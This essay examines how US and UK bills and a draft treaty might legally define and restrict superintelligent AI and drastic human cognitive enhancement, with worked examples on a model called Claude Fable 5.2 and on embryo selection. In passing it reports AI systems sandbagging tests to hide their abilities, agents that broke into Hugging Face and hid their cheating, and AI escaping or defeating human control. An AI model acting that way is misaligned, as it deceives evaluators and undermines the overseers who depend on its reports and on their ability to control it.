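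Without the word "match", the comparison no longer covers AGI. A machine that did every desk job exactly as well as a competent employee would be illegal under the summary but legal under the later test, unless it could also disempower humanity. Such a machine could still be dangerous, since its owner could run thousands of copies day and night, but a ban on it might also have covered Astra.

"Most domains" is also a stricter condition than "a broad range". If a regulator lists 40 fields of mental work and a system beats people in 15 of them, including law, programming and biology, the system arguably covers a broad range of fields but fewer than half of them.

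The summary also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, omits this provision. Developers can often improve a finished model with little effort by giving it better tools, more time to work or a short extra round of training. Without the provision, a company could keep a model just below the forbidden level and leave its customers to make the final improvement.

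Both versions leave open which people the system has to outperform. The average adult cannot read an X-ray or translate Finnish, so a chatbot already outperforms the average adult in many subjects. Outperforming the best specialist in every subject is far harder. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids the ambiguity by referring to "all humans". Under the American ban, a judge who read "human cognitive performance" as the performance of a typical person might find that the law covered products its sponsors did not intend to ban.

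The way a regulator divides mental work into domains could also decide whether a system is legal. If the regulator lists eight domains and a system beats people in four of them, including mathematics, the system is legal because four of eight is not most. But if the regulator splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, and the system is superhuman in each, the same system beats people in six of ten domains and becomes illegal. Legislators could reduce this problem by putting the list in the statute, though developers would then know which domains to neglect to keep their systems legal.

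Before training a model, a developer can only forecast its results from those of smaller models. During training, the developer can test saved copies of the unfinished model, which may give some warning. The developer can't get firm results until the model is finished, and even those can change when someone finds a better way to use it.

Tests are also better at showing that an ability exists than that it doesn't. The House of Lords Library describes "sandbagging", in which an AI system underperforms on a test to hide what it can do. A high score would therefore be stronger evidence for the prosecution than a low score would be for the defence.

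### Autonomy, generality and intelligence combined

In *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay that develops the argument of *Close the Gates*, Aguirre takes AGI to stand for autonomous general intelligence. Autonomy means acting without supervision, generality means breadth of ability, and intelligence means skill at mental tasks. This definition depends less on a machine beating people at everything. Aguirre argues that people should not build systems with a high degree of all three properties.

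This test would allow many useful machines. A chess program is extremely skilled, but only at chess. A self-driving car drives well on its own but can't do anything else. A chatbot that only answers questions has breadth and skill, but the user has to act on the answers. In each case people still have to do much of the work. A machine that combined breadth, skill and autonomy could replace a person entirely, and might also manage without people.

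The test misses dangerous specialized systems. A program that could only break into computer networks would fall outside the ban because it lacks generality, even if it worked without supervision and outperformed every human hacker. Aguirre would place lighter rules on systems that are strong in two of the properties and cap computing power to stop anyone from building the most powerful ones.

A regulator could measure autonomy by how long a system works before it needs help. But autonomy often comes from the software around a model. A programmer can turn a question-answering model into an agent with a short program that carries out the model's suggestions and reports the results back to it. Before training begins, a developer's plans would show whether it intends to train the model on long unsupervised tasks, but not what software customers might later attach to it. A model approved as a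 harmless chatbot could therefore be running thousands of agents within a month.

An earlier American bill used similar features for a milder purpose. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that a government programme would have to assess systems that can work alone for long periods, equal or surpass people in most fields and perhaps rewrite themselves to escape control. These features are better reasons to inspect a system than to ban it, because many harmless programs could edit the files they run from and so, in some sense, rewrite themselves.

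### Power to defeat the state

The other test in the American bill covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It includes systems that the comparison with people would miss, such as one that is poor at poetry, history and most other subjects but capable enough in hacking, weapons and persuasion to seize power.

The sponsors also changed this wording in September. In the summary, disempowering humanity included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". In the later press release, the sponsors kept "overthrowing", dropped "undermining" and added the destruction of humanity. A program that spread lies about an election might undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it, so the later wording leaves such programs out. It also makes it harder for a future administration to call a critic's software an illegal superintelligence.

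The fall of a single government would not disempower humanity, yet the sponsors count it as an example of disempowerment. A system that could carry out a coup in Washington for human plotters might therefore meet the definition, even though people would still be in charge afterwards.

The British bill relies entirely on a definition of this kind and makes no comparison with human intelligence. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Section 2 of the May 2026 draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter that learns from its mistakes.

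Section 3 defines the forbidden kind of AI, an artificial superintelligence system, as one that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

ControlAI had published the text for Parliament by 7 September, when MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) appeared. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and Mondaq both quote the definition as Sobel introduced it on 8 September. It differs from the May draft only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities", which doesn't change the meaning because the singular normally includes the plural in British statutes. The September version also keeps the plan to monitor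 and restrict precursors, which the May draft sets out in detail.

Section 3 would leave courts much to interpret. It joins the four authorities with "and", but the drafters can hardly have meant to allow a system that could defeat the army and the government as long as the police could resist it. "Circumvent" is also much weaker than "neutralise", since any successful fraudster circumvents the police, although the bill would also require serious damage to national security.

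Section 3 does not require the system to act on its own. An AI weapon under a general's complete control could therefore qualify, and the Ministry of Defence would have no exemption because the prohibition binds the Crown (the state). ControlAI and Sobel used a narrower definition, which would exclude the general's weapon, when they proposed a "kill switch" amendment to a different bill, on cyber security. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upset international stability.

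Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the British bill as defining superintelligence "by its outcomes". Section 3 actually concerns what a system can do, so officials would not have to wait for it to cause damage. But the bill still faces the main legal objection to outcome-based definitions, that nothing meets them until someone has built a system with the forbidden power. By then, the police might be unable to act, as the sponsors fear. If the police did seize the system and switch it off, the defence could cite their success as evidence that it had never been a superintelligence.

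Officials could not directly test whether an AI could win a real coup, so they would have to infer its power from how well it hacks, persuades and plans in simulated settings. Competent experts could easily disagree about what the results meant.

Section 7 of ControlAI's proposed law would make it an offence to work intentionally to develop superintelligence, or to work with reckless disregard for the risk of developing it. A prosecutor would not need to show that anyone had built a superintelligence, just as a charge of attempted murder does not require a death. A company also could not defend itself by promising to keep its superintelligence obedient, because an obedient system that can defeat the army would still meet the definition.

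This works well when a company openly announces that it is building superintelligence, as several have, but less well when a company says it only wants to make a better programming assistant. The prosecutor would then have to show what the work was likely to produce, which the researchers may not know. The rules on precursors are meant to give prosecutors more concrete evidence to use.

### Resources, skills and research that lead to superintelligence

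Under section 4 of the British draft, a precursor resource has to be something officials can measure by quantity, capacity or throughput. It also has to be an essential input to work that materially contributes to superintelligence, and the home secretary has to name it in regulations.

The home secretary would have to name compute, which here means the capacity of chips and devices designed or configured mainly to speed up AI. This would include a data centre full of AI chips but not an ordinary laptop. Officials can measure compute before training starts, but it does not reliably show what a developer intends, since the same chips could train a weather model. The draft would therefore require suppliers to keep records of who uses compute, without making it a crime to own.

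Section 5 lists four precursor skills as signs that a system is approaching superintelligence:

- Cybersecurity attack, which means gaining unauthorised access to computer systems or networks.
- Human manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving people into actions that would foreseeably cause serious harm. The system's success must not depend much on what the action is, so a program that can sell only one kind of fraudulent investment would not count.
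- Financial resource acquisition, which means obtaining enough money, credit or income to acquire services, staff, infrastructure or other resources.
- High-risk technology development, which means designing, making, modifying or procuring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or robots capable of causing physical harm.

Under the draft, a system has one of these skills only if it can exercise the skill independently. A system is no less independent because a human supplies money, follows its instructions, or has only "nominal or perfunctory" involvement.

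Some of the wording is too broad. The fourth skill covers procuring vehicles capable of causing physical harm, and any vehicle can cause physical harm. Under a literal reading, an AI agent that can order a van online has some of this skill, although a sensible court would probably ask whether the van posed a substantial risk to the public.

A model could have all four skills and still be legal. The draft targets "material improvement" in a skill, meaning an increase that an AI testing expert would consider meaningful. Under section 7, work designed to produce such an improvement counts as facilitating superintelligence, even if the developer has no interest in it. If the improvement was a side effect, section 8 presumes that the work carried a substantial risk, and the court would ask whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have gone ahead.

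Training an AI for other purposes would often improve its precursor skills as a side effect. For example, a model that gets better at finding faults in software also gets better at exploiting them. The draft therefore requires developers to identify and manage abilities that carry over into the precursor skills, and requires the home secretary to keep the burden on developers proportionate. A security firm that trained an AI agent to break into its clients' networks and report the weak points would be in a worse position, because it would be improving a precursor skill on purpose and section 7 rules out good intentions as a defence.

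The draft also does not make clear what a regulator should compare a new model with. Section 13 defines an improvement as an increase in "the AI system's capacity", but a model has no skills when its training begins. Read literally, this means that a small company that reproduced a rival's two-year-old model from scratch would have caused a large improvement, though it had added almost nothing to the danger. The home secretary could set thresholds to deal with this, but under the draft a court would consider them as evidence and would not have to treat them as conclusive.

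Section 6 adds a third category, precursor accelerants, which are scientific or technological objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The home secretary would have to include automated AI research in this category, meaning the aim of enabling AI systems to do much of AI research and development with material autonomy. That work includes choosing hypotheses, training and testing models, generating training data and designing AI chips. Casar raised a similar concern in the 23 September press release, saying that his bill with Sanders would immediately halt the capacity for AI to develop new AI "instead of humans".

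Because an accelerant is an objective, officials could identify it from research plans before anyone trained anything. Section 6 is therefore the draft's strongest answer to the problem of acting too late. It also means that a laboratory would break the law by trying to automate its research, even if the AI researchers it built turned out to be useless.

However, the definition of material autonomy has an important gap. An AI system has material autonomy only if it shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. The drafters excluded perfunctory human involvement when they defined the skills, but not here. A manager who approved an AI system's plans every morning without reading them might therefore keep the project legal. Parliament could close the gap by copying the wording from section 5.

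The American bill also covers precursors to superintelligence, but reporters describe its approach differently. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan reports that the bill's official summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

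A ban on every system that can deceive would cover most of the AI industry's products, whereas a list of warning signs would only help the new department decide where to look. Any capable chatbot can write a convincing lie, and according to Axios, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. If the sponsors want the stricter rule, they would need to specify how much deception the law would allow.

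### The definitions applied to Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of November 2026, is a good test case because its results on both paid work and research are public. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

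In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Fable averaged 82 per cent when graded by hand, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings.

Fable's legality would be open to dispute under the American summary of 3 September. A prosecutor could argue that a system that matches professionals on two projects in five already matches humans across a broad range of tasks. Anthropic could reply that Fable fails on the rest and never met Epoch's standard.

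The introduced bill requires a system to exceed people in most domains or tasks, which favours Anthropic if the court compares Fable with professionals. Fable equalled or outperformed the professional on 41.3 per cent of projects, so it did better on fewer than half. Few ordinary adults could complete a typical professional design or programming project, so Fable might well be illegal if the court compared it with them instead.

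Neither score measures whether Fable could overthrow a government. The House of Lords Library reports that experts agree current systems cannot undermine human control, though some of these systems have begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities needed. Fable is therefore probably legal under the American test of disempowerment.

The British definition is a little less safe for Anthropic, because "circumvent" is a weak requirement. If Anthropic's earlier model Mythos could break into classified British systems as it reportedly did into American ones, it might seriously damage national security by circumventing the intelligence services. A court could then find that Mythos was legally a superintelligence, even though nobody calls it one. Hacking tests would be needed to determine whether Fable could do this, because freelance projects and research tasks don't measure that ability.

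Fable comes closest to the forbidden category under Aguirre's test. It completes projects without supervision and works in many fields, so it has considerable autonomy and generality. It is less clear whether it has a high degree of intelligence. If that means the level of a competent professional, Fable reaches it on some work but not on most. Another year of progress like the last one would remove the doubt.

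Improving Fable would be legally riskier than selling it. The British draft lists the ability to obtain money or income independently as its third precursor skill, and the Remote Labor Index measures how well an AI agent does work that people pay for. If Anthropic trained a successor to do better on freelance projects, it could be accused of deliberately improving a precursor skill. Anthropic could reasonably answer that the agent is given its projects in the test, and that finding clients and collecting payment are separate abilities. A developer who wanted to sell a complete digital freelancer could not use that defense, because the product would need those abilities too.

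Anthropic's own research methods would be harder to judge. Outlook India reports that the company is delegating a growing share of its development work to AI agents, though no one has yet fully automated the creation of a successor. Epoch's evidence that the models are mediocre researchers would not help Anthropic under section 6, because the offence is pursuing the objective. The outcome would depend on whether Anthropic's staff had approved the agents' aims and methods before each material stage.

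In the United States, the temporary pause would affect this work before the permanent ban did. The Standard reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a level that Fable almost certainly exceeds. Anthropic could not modify or fine-tune Fable, or train a successor above the threshold, until the pause ended.

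## How a law would define drastic cognitive enhancement

A law against drastic enhancement would have to define where the human range ends, and the most familiar measure is IQ. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. If ability followed a bell curve even at the extremes, the cleverest of the world's eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A couple whose children would otherwise average 100 would have to add about 95 points to produce a child beyond the human range. Legislators might want to set the limit well below that, because thousands of people with an IQ of 180 could be harder to restrain than one person with an IQ of 200. No technique in use today comes close to producing an IQ of 180 or 200.

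### Drugs and brain implants

Stimulants such as methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and modafinil act on brain chemicals, including dopamine, that help people stay alert and keep to a task. They improve healthy people's thinking only slightly. Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled the results of earlier trials in 2020 and found that methylphenidate improved healthy adults' test performance by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and modafinil by roughly half as much.

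Even that may overstate the benefit on harder problems. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people either a stimulant or a placebo and asked them to pick the most valuable set of items that fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, the volunteers worked longer and tried more combinations, but chose their moves less well and ended up with slightly worse sets.

A brain implant uses electrodes to pick up nerve signals, which a computer turns into words or movements. So far, doctors have used implants mainly to restore lost abilities. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues enabled a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly to produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues came closer to enhancement. They recorded the signals in epilepsy patients' brains when the patients memorised something successfully,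 played similar signals back through the electrodes, and improved the patients' recall by about 35 per cent. Nobody has shown that this would help a person whose memory is already good.

Enthusiasts hope that implants will eventually connect people directly to AI. Anyone with a phone can already consult an AI, so an implant would have to provide a much faster or closer connection to make a difference. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, far more slowly than their senses take in information. If they are right, the limit is mostly in the brain, and even with a faster connection the AI would do most of the thinking. The person and the AI together could still be formidable, but a court would be dealing mainly with a powerful AI, to which the definitions in the AI bills would already apply.

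### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produce several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the estimated effects of many genetic variants to give a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait such as height or intelligence. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, without altering any DNA.

American companies already sell this service. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* describes one of them, Nucleus Genomics, which offers predictions of intelligence along with height and eye colour. A full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection typically costs $50,000 to $200,000, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*.

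A short formula gives the expected benefit of choosing the highest-scoring embryo over a random one:

expected gain = i(n) × r × σ

Here i(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is about 1.54. The spread in IQ among siblings, σ, is smaller than in the whole population because siblings share parents and a home. About half of the variance lies within families, so σ is 15/√2, or 10.6 points.

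The remaining term, r, is the correlation between the score and the trait among siblings. Companies can make a score look better by testing it on unrelated people, because it then also picks up differences in wealth and upbringing that correlate with particular genes. Emily Merchant of UC Davis cites a score for years of schooling that explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings.

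In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev reports that an older polygenic score for IQ explained 4.9 per cent of the variance among siblings. The correlation is the square root of that share, or 0.22, so the expected gain from ten embryos is 1.54 × 0.22 × 10.6, or about 3.6 points. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), by Ehud Karavani and colleagues, gave a similar average gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the time.

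Newer scores do better. In September 2026 Nucleus advertised a gain of 14 points, but that is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the score would get an average embryo, so the real benefit is about 7 points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company's own technical paper says the same. According to the technical paper, the score explains about 19 per cent of the variance among siblings. That makes r about 0.44, and the formula then gives 7.1 points. In *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, the blogger Scott Alexander mentions 6 to 9 points for Herasight, a competing company.

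The arithmetic behind Nucleus's claim is sound, but the 19 per cent is open to question. Gusev calculated from a large study of siblings that even an ideal score of this type could explain only 14 per cent. The two figures are on different scales because Nucleus tested its score against a short reasoning quiz, on which a person's results can vary noticeably between sittings, and then adjusted the figure upwards to remove this noise. The adjustment is reasonable, since genes affect ability and not luck on the day. But if results from two sittings correlate at about 0.6, as earlier researchers found, the score explains only 11 or 12 per cent of the variance in actual quiz results, which is below Gusev's limit.

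An average gain is also a poor predictor of any one child's intelligence. With r at 0.44, the higher-scoring of two siblings would be the more intelligent one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Freedom Bunker reports that the company said it would appeal.

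More accurate genetic scores would increase the gain from embryo selection, up to a point. In *Embryo selection*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated that common variants account for about a third of the variance in IQ, and calculated that selecting embryos with a score that captured their full effect would gain about 9 points.

| Score used to choose the best of ten embryos | Variance explained among siblings | r | Expected gain in IQ points |
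|---|---|---|---|
| Older IQ score | 4.9% | 0.22 | 3.6 |
| Ceiling estimated from the sibling study | 14% | 0.37 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus's 2026 score, after adjustment | 19% | 0.44 | 7.1 |
| All common variants, on Gwern's assumption | 33% | 0.57 | 9.4 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 1.00 | 16.3 |

Perfect prediction is impossible because upbringing and chance also affect intelligence. Even with perfect prediction and 1,000 embryos to choose from, i(n) would rise only to 3.24 and the gain to 34 points. About one person in 85 has an IQ of 134 or more. Choosing once from a single couple's embryos therefore cannot produce anyone beyond the human range, except perhaps when the parents are already near its edge.

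Repeated embryo selection might produce drastic enhancement. If scientists could make eggs and sperm from the cells of selected embryos, they could combine them to create new embryos, select again, and repeat this for many generations in a laboratory without anyone being born. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that ten rounds of selecting the best of ten embryos could add up to 130 IQ points, assuming nearly perfect knowledge of the genes involved. With Nucleus's genetic score, ten rounds would add at most 71 points, and probably far fewer, because each round would reduce genetic variation and make the score less reliable. Researchers have produced eggs from stem cells in mice, and the startup Conception is trying to make human eggs from blood cells. City News Service describes this work as being at the frontier of biotechnology and much less developed than the embryo screening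 already on sale.

### Editing genes in embryos

Heritable gene editing could enhance cognition much more than embryo selection could, because editing could in principle add any known variant, while selection is limited to the variants the parents carry.

The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA, and in human embryos this has caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer technique, base editing, changes one letter of DNA at a time. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies in which scientists used base editing on human embryos with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a UCLA biologist who was not involved in the studies, thought six years earlier that editing embryos was a non-starter, but now thinks it might eventually treat disease. Scientists also use base editing to study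 how embryos develop. According to *Base editing reveals role of master gene* (Newcastle University, 2026), one team used it to show that an embryo needs a gene called NANOG to form the future body.

Correcting a single-gene disease may take one edit, but thousands of variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, adding 95 points would take 475 successful edits. Researchers often know only that a helpful variant lies somewhere in a stretch of DNA, and editing its neighbour would achieve nothing. Many variants affect several traits at once, and nobody knows whether the benefits would keep adding up if hundreds were changed in one person. Editing could plausibly take people beyond the human range one day, but not with present tools.

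### Running a copy of a brain

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then simulating them on a computer. At first, the copy would be no smarter than the original. But a copy that ran 100 times faster than a living brain could do a year's thinking in less than four days, and its owner could run many at once. If it worked, emulation would exceed the human range more clearly than any other route.

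Simulating a human brain is a long way off. In 2024, scientists published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, and in 2025 they published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation would need, including how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience.

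A law against altering human beings would not cover emulation, because the original person would be unchanged. ControlAI's British draft defines an AI system as software that adapts in ways its makers did not fully specify, and an emulation would meet that definition. An emulation capable of defeating the state would therefore probably be an illegal superintelligence under that draft, even though it would be a copy of a human mind.

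### Where a legislator could draw the line

The most familiar rule separates therapy from enhancement, allowing doctors to treat the sick but not to improve the healthy. A strict version would forbid vaccines, which give healthy people new immunity, so most versions also allow prevention.

The line between therapy and enhancement is especially hard to draw for intelligence because disability shades into ordinary ability. Sarah Munday and Julian Savulescu give an example in *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*. The company Genomic Prediction offered to screen embryos for intellectual disability and set its cut-off at a predicted IQ of 75, although the clinical cut-off is 70, so it was already selecting against some embryos in the low but normal range. Under the company's rule, choosing an embryo with a predicted IQ of 76 over one with 74 would count as therapy,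 but choosing 78 over 76 would not.

The larger weakness, for anyone worried about powerful agents, is that a treatment can raise an ability beyond the normal range. A memory implant approved for dementia might leave a patient with a better memory than anyone else alive, even though the doctor only meant to treat the dementia.

Most existing law depends instead on whether a change is heritable. Descendants cannot consent to a heritable change, and a mistake could spread through the population. The rule is also fairly easy to apply, because an inspector can check whether a clinic altered the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo before starting a pregnancy. Harmless cases can still be hard to classify. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a little DNA of their own, and since 2015 Britain has let some women replace the faulty mitochondria in their eggs with a donor's. Daughters born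 this way can pass the donated mitochondria on to their children. The government opposed genetic modification, so to allow the treatment it defined modification as a change to the DNA in the cell's nucleus.

A ban on heritable changes would not cover implants or emulation. It might not cover repeated embryo selection either, since scientists could carry out every round without deliberately editing any DNA.

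A law could forbid any enhancement that took a person beyond a threshold of ability, such as an IQ of 190. This definition would match the danger most directly, and it would still allow disease prevention and modest improvements. But IQ ranks people against a sample of test-takers, and if the bell curve holds that far up, only about eight people alive would reach 190, so nobody could design a test that reliably distinguished 190 from 210. Embryos also can't take a test, and by the time an enhanced child could, officials could only prosecute the clinic.

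The law would therefore have to set its threshold by a procedure's predicted result. Suppose Parliament banned any procedure expected to add more than 30 points. Every procedure now on sale would remain legal, and so would choosing among ten embryos with a perfect predictor. A laboratory that repeated the selection at 7 points a round would break the law in the fifth round. But the regulator would need an accurate value of r, and companies that advertise the highest defensible estimate to parents would have a strong incentive to give inspectors a low one.

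Finally, a statute could list forbidden techniques. Doctors would know what was illegal, but the list would go out of date, and people could get around it by rearranging the steps of a procedure. British clinics may test embryos only for approved medical purposes, but in December 2025 the Guardian reported that some patients were obtaining their embryos' raw genetic data from the clinic and sending it to Herasight in the United States, which ranked the embryos by predicted IQ.

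The lines give very different answers in particular cases. The last column applies the draft convention that Annas and colleagues proposed in 2002.

| Case | Ban on enhancement | Ban on heritable changes | Threshold of ability | 2002 draft convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a disease gene in an embryo | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Cloning a person of average ability | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden |
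| Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos for IQ | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ten rounds of embryo selection in a laboratory | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Forbidden if the predicted gain is large enough | Probably allowed |
| Hundreds of edits for intelligence | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if the predicted gain is large enough | Forbidden |
| An implant that takes a healthy adult beyond the human range | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

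A drafter could combine the threshold with a list of techniques. The statute would forbid any procedure likely to take a person beyond a stated level, and would presume that certain techniques, such as making many edits for intelligence, were likely to do so. The British AI draft uses precursors in a similar way. For embryo selection, the obvious precursor to watch would be making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, since repeated selection depends on it. Restricting that technique outright would also hurt infertile couples who only want a child of their own.

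### The articles of the 2002 draft convention

The preamble to the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species mentions changes so great that they might produce a new human species or subspecies, and the danger of genocide or slavery. The operative articles set no such threshold.

Article 1 would require states to prohibit anyone from starting, or trying to start, a pregnancy "or other form of gestation" with embryos or reproductive cells that have undergone intentional inheritable genetic modification. The phrase about gestation would cover an artificial womb. Article 2 contains the same prohibition for cloning. Because both articles apply only when someone starts or tries to start gestation, the embryo research of 2026 would be legal as long as it stayed in the laboratory.

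Article 3 would require states to oversee fertility clinics and embryo laboratories and hold them to standards of consent, safety and ethics. Article 4 would set up a conference of the parties and a secretariat, and Article 5 would forbid reservations, so no state could join while exempting itself from a clause. Article 6 defines the terms. It counts the precursors of eggs and sperm as reproductive cells, which closes the loophole of editing a cell before it becomes an egg.

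The draft therefore forbids techniques regardless of what they achieve. Creating a child whose parents had removed the gene for Huntington's disease would be as illegal as creating one with a predicted IQ of 250. This follows from the precautionary reasoning of Annas and colleagues, but it means the ban poorly matches the fear expressed in the draft's preamble.

The prohibitions omit embryo selection because the drafters treated it as a matter for regulation. A list of further issues attached to an earlier version suggested that countries might require a licence for genetic screening of embryos outside the womb. In 2002 nobody could usefully score embryos for intelligence, and parents screened them mainly for serious single-gene diseases.

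### The law in force

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, is the nearest thing to an international ban. It combines two of the lines above by allowing interventions in the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to introduce "any modification in the genome of any descendants". It therefore also forbids the genetic enhancement of adults, but it does not apply to drugs or implants. About 30 states have ratified the treaty. Britain and Germany have never signed it, though both restrict heritable editing under their own laws. A Council of Europe committee re-examined Article 13, decided against amending it and published clarifications in 2022.

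According to *Heritable human genome editing*, international human rights law has traditionally been read as prohibiting changes to the human germline. But treaties bind only the states that join them, so most actual restrictions are national. Hunt reports that 70 countries have laws that oppose heritable editing.

Japan joined the countries with criminal penalties in 2026. Its parliament passed the law on 17 July to prevent the birth of "designer babies", as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports. Japan had already prohibited the practice, but without a penalty. From 24 July 2027, it will be a crime to transfer an edited embryo, egg or sperm into a person's reproductive tract, according to UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*. Researchers may still edit embryos under ministry supervision, and doctors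 may edit a patient's other cells. Like the 2002 draft, the law applies to a technique and contains no measure of ability.

The United States has no federal criminal ban on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but doing so would require the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to permit a clinical trial. Since December 2015, Congress has included a clause in the FDA's annual funding law that forbids the agency to spend money even on acknowledging an application for such a trial, so none can lawfully begin. The clause expires with each funding law unless Congress renews it. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks, and Congress included it again in the law for the 2026 budget year.

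In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. Their call is not binding and is weaker than the permanent bans many countries already have. It matters most where the law is unclear or temporary. Later that year an American startup, Preventive, announced nearly $30 million in funding to research whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease.

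None of these rules covers choosing among unedited embryos. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) tells fertility doctors not to use polygenic scores to select for traits such as intelligence, and not to offer them for disease risk until there is better evidence. This is professional guidance, so a clinic that ignores it breaks no law. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls federal oversight fragmented and inadequate. It objects to embryo screening in general, including for disease, on the grounds that it stigmatises disability and weakens parents' unconditional love. A gain of 7 IQ points would not create the kind of person that a ban on drastic enhancement is meant to prevent.

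In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which covers brain implants. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use in children, and warns employers against monitoring workers' brains. It is not binding, and it does not limit how far an implant may raise an adult's abilities. For now, the main legal obstacle to an implant that enhances healthy adults is ordinary medical device law, under which a company would have to persuade a regulator that the benefits justified brain surgery.

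## Limiting computing power and research, and checking compliance

Nobody can test an AI system before it exists, so the most detailed plans for a ban restrict the computing power and research used to build it, with tests of ability as a backup. Officials can count chips, find out who owns them and calculate how much training they could do.

The fullest plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Its 15-article draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states. The two countries would form an executive council, which could add members later, and a technical body would do the daily work. The researchers accept that neither government is worried enough to sign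 it yet.

The plan relies on AI chips being made by only a few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory onward. China is building its own supply chain, but its factories would also be large and hard to hide.

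### Three thresholds for training

The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Anyone could do a training run of up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations without permission. Above that, a developer would have to declare the run in advance and show officials all the code and data. Training could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, had approved it in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the unfinished model showed worrying abilities.

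The draft forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> applies to further training of existing models.

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using all of these models, but nobody could train a new one with that much computation. The pause in the American bill would start at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times higher.

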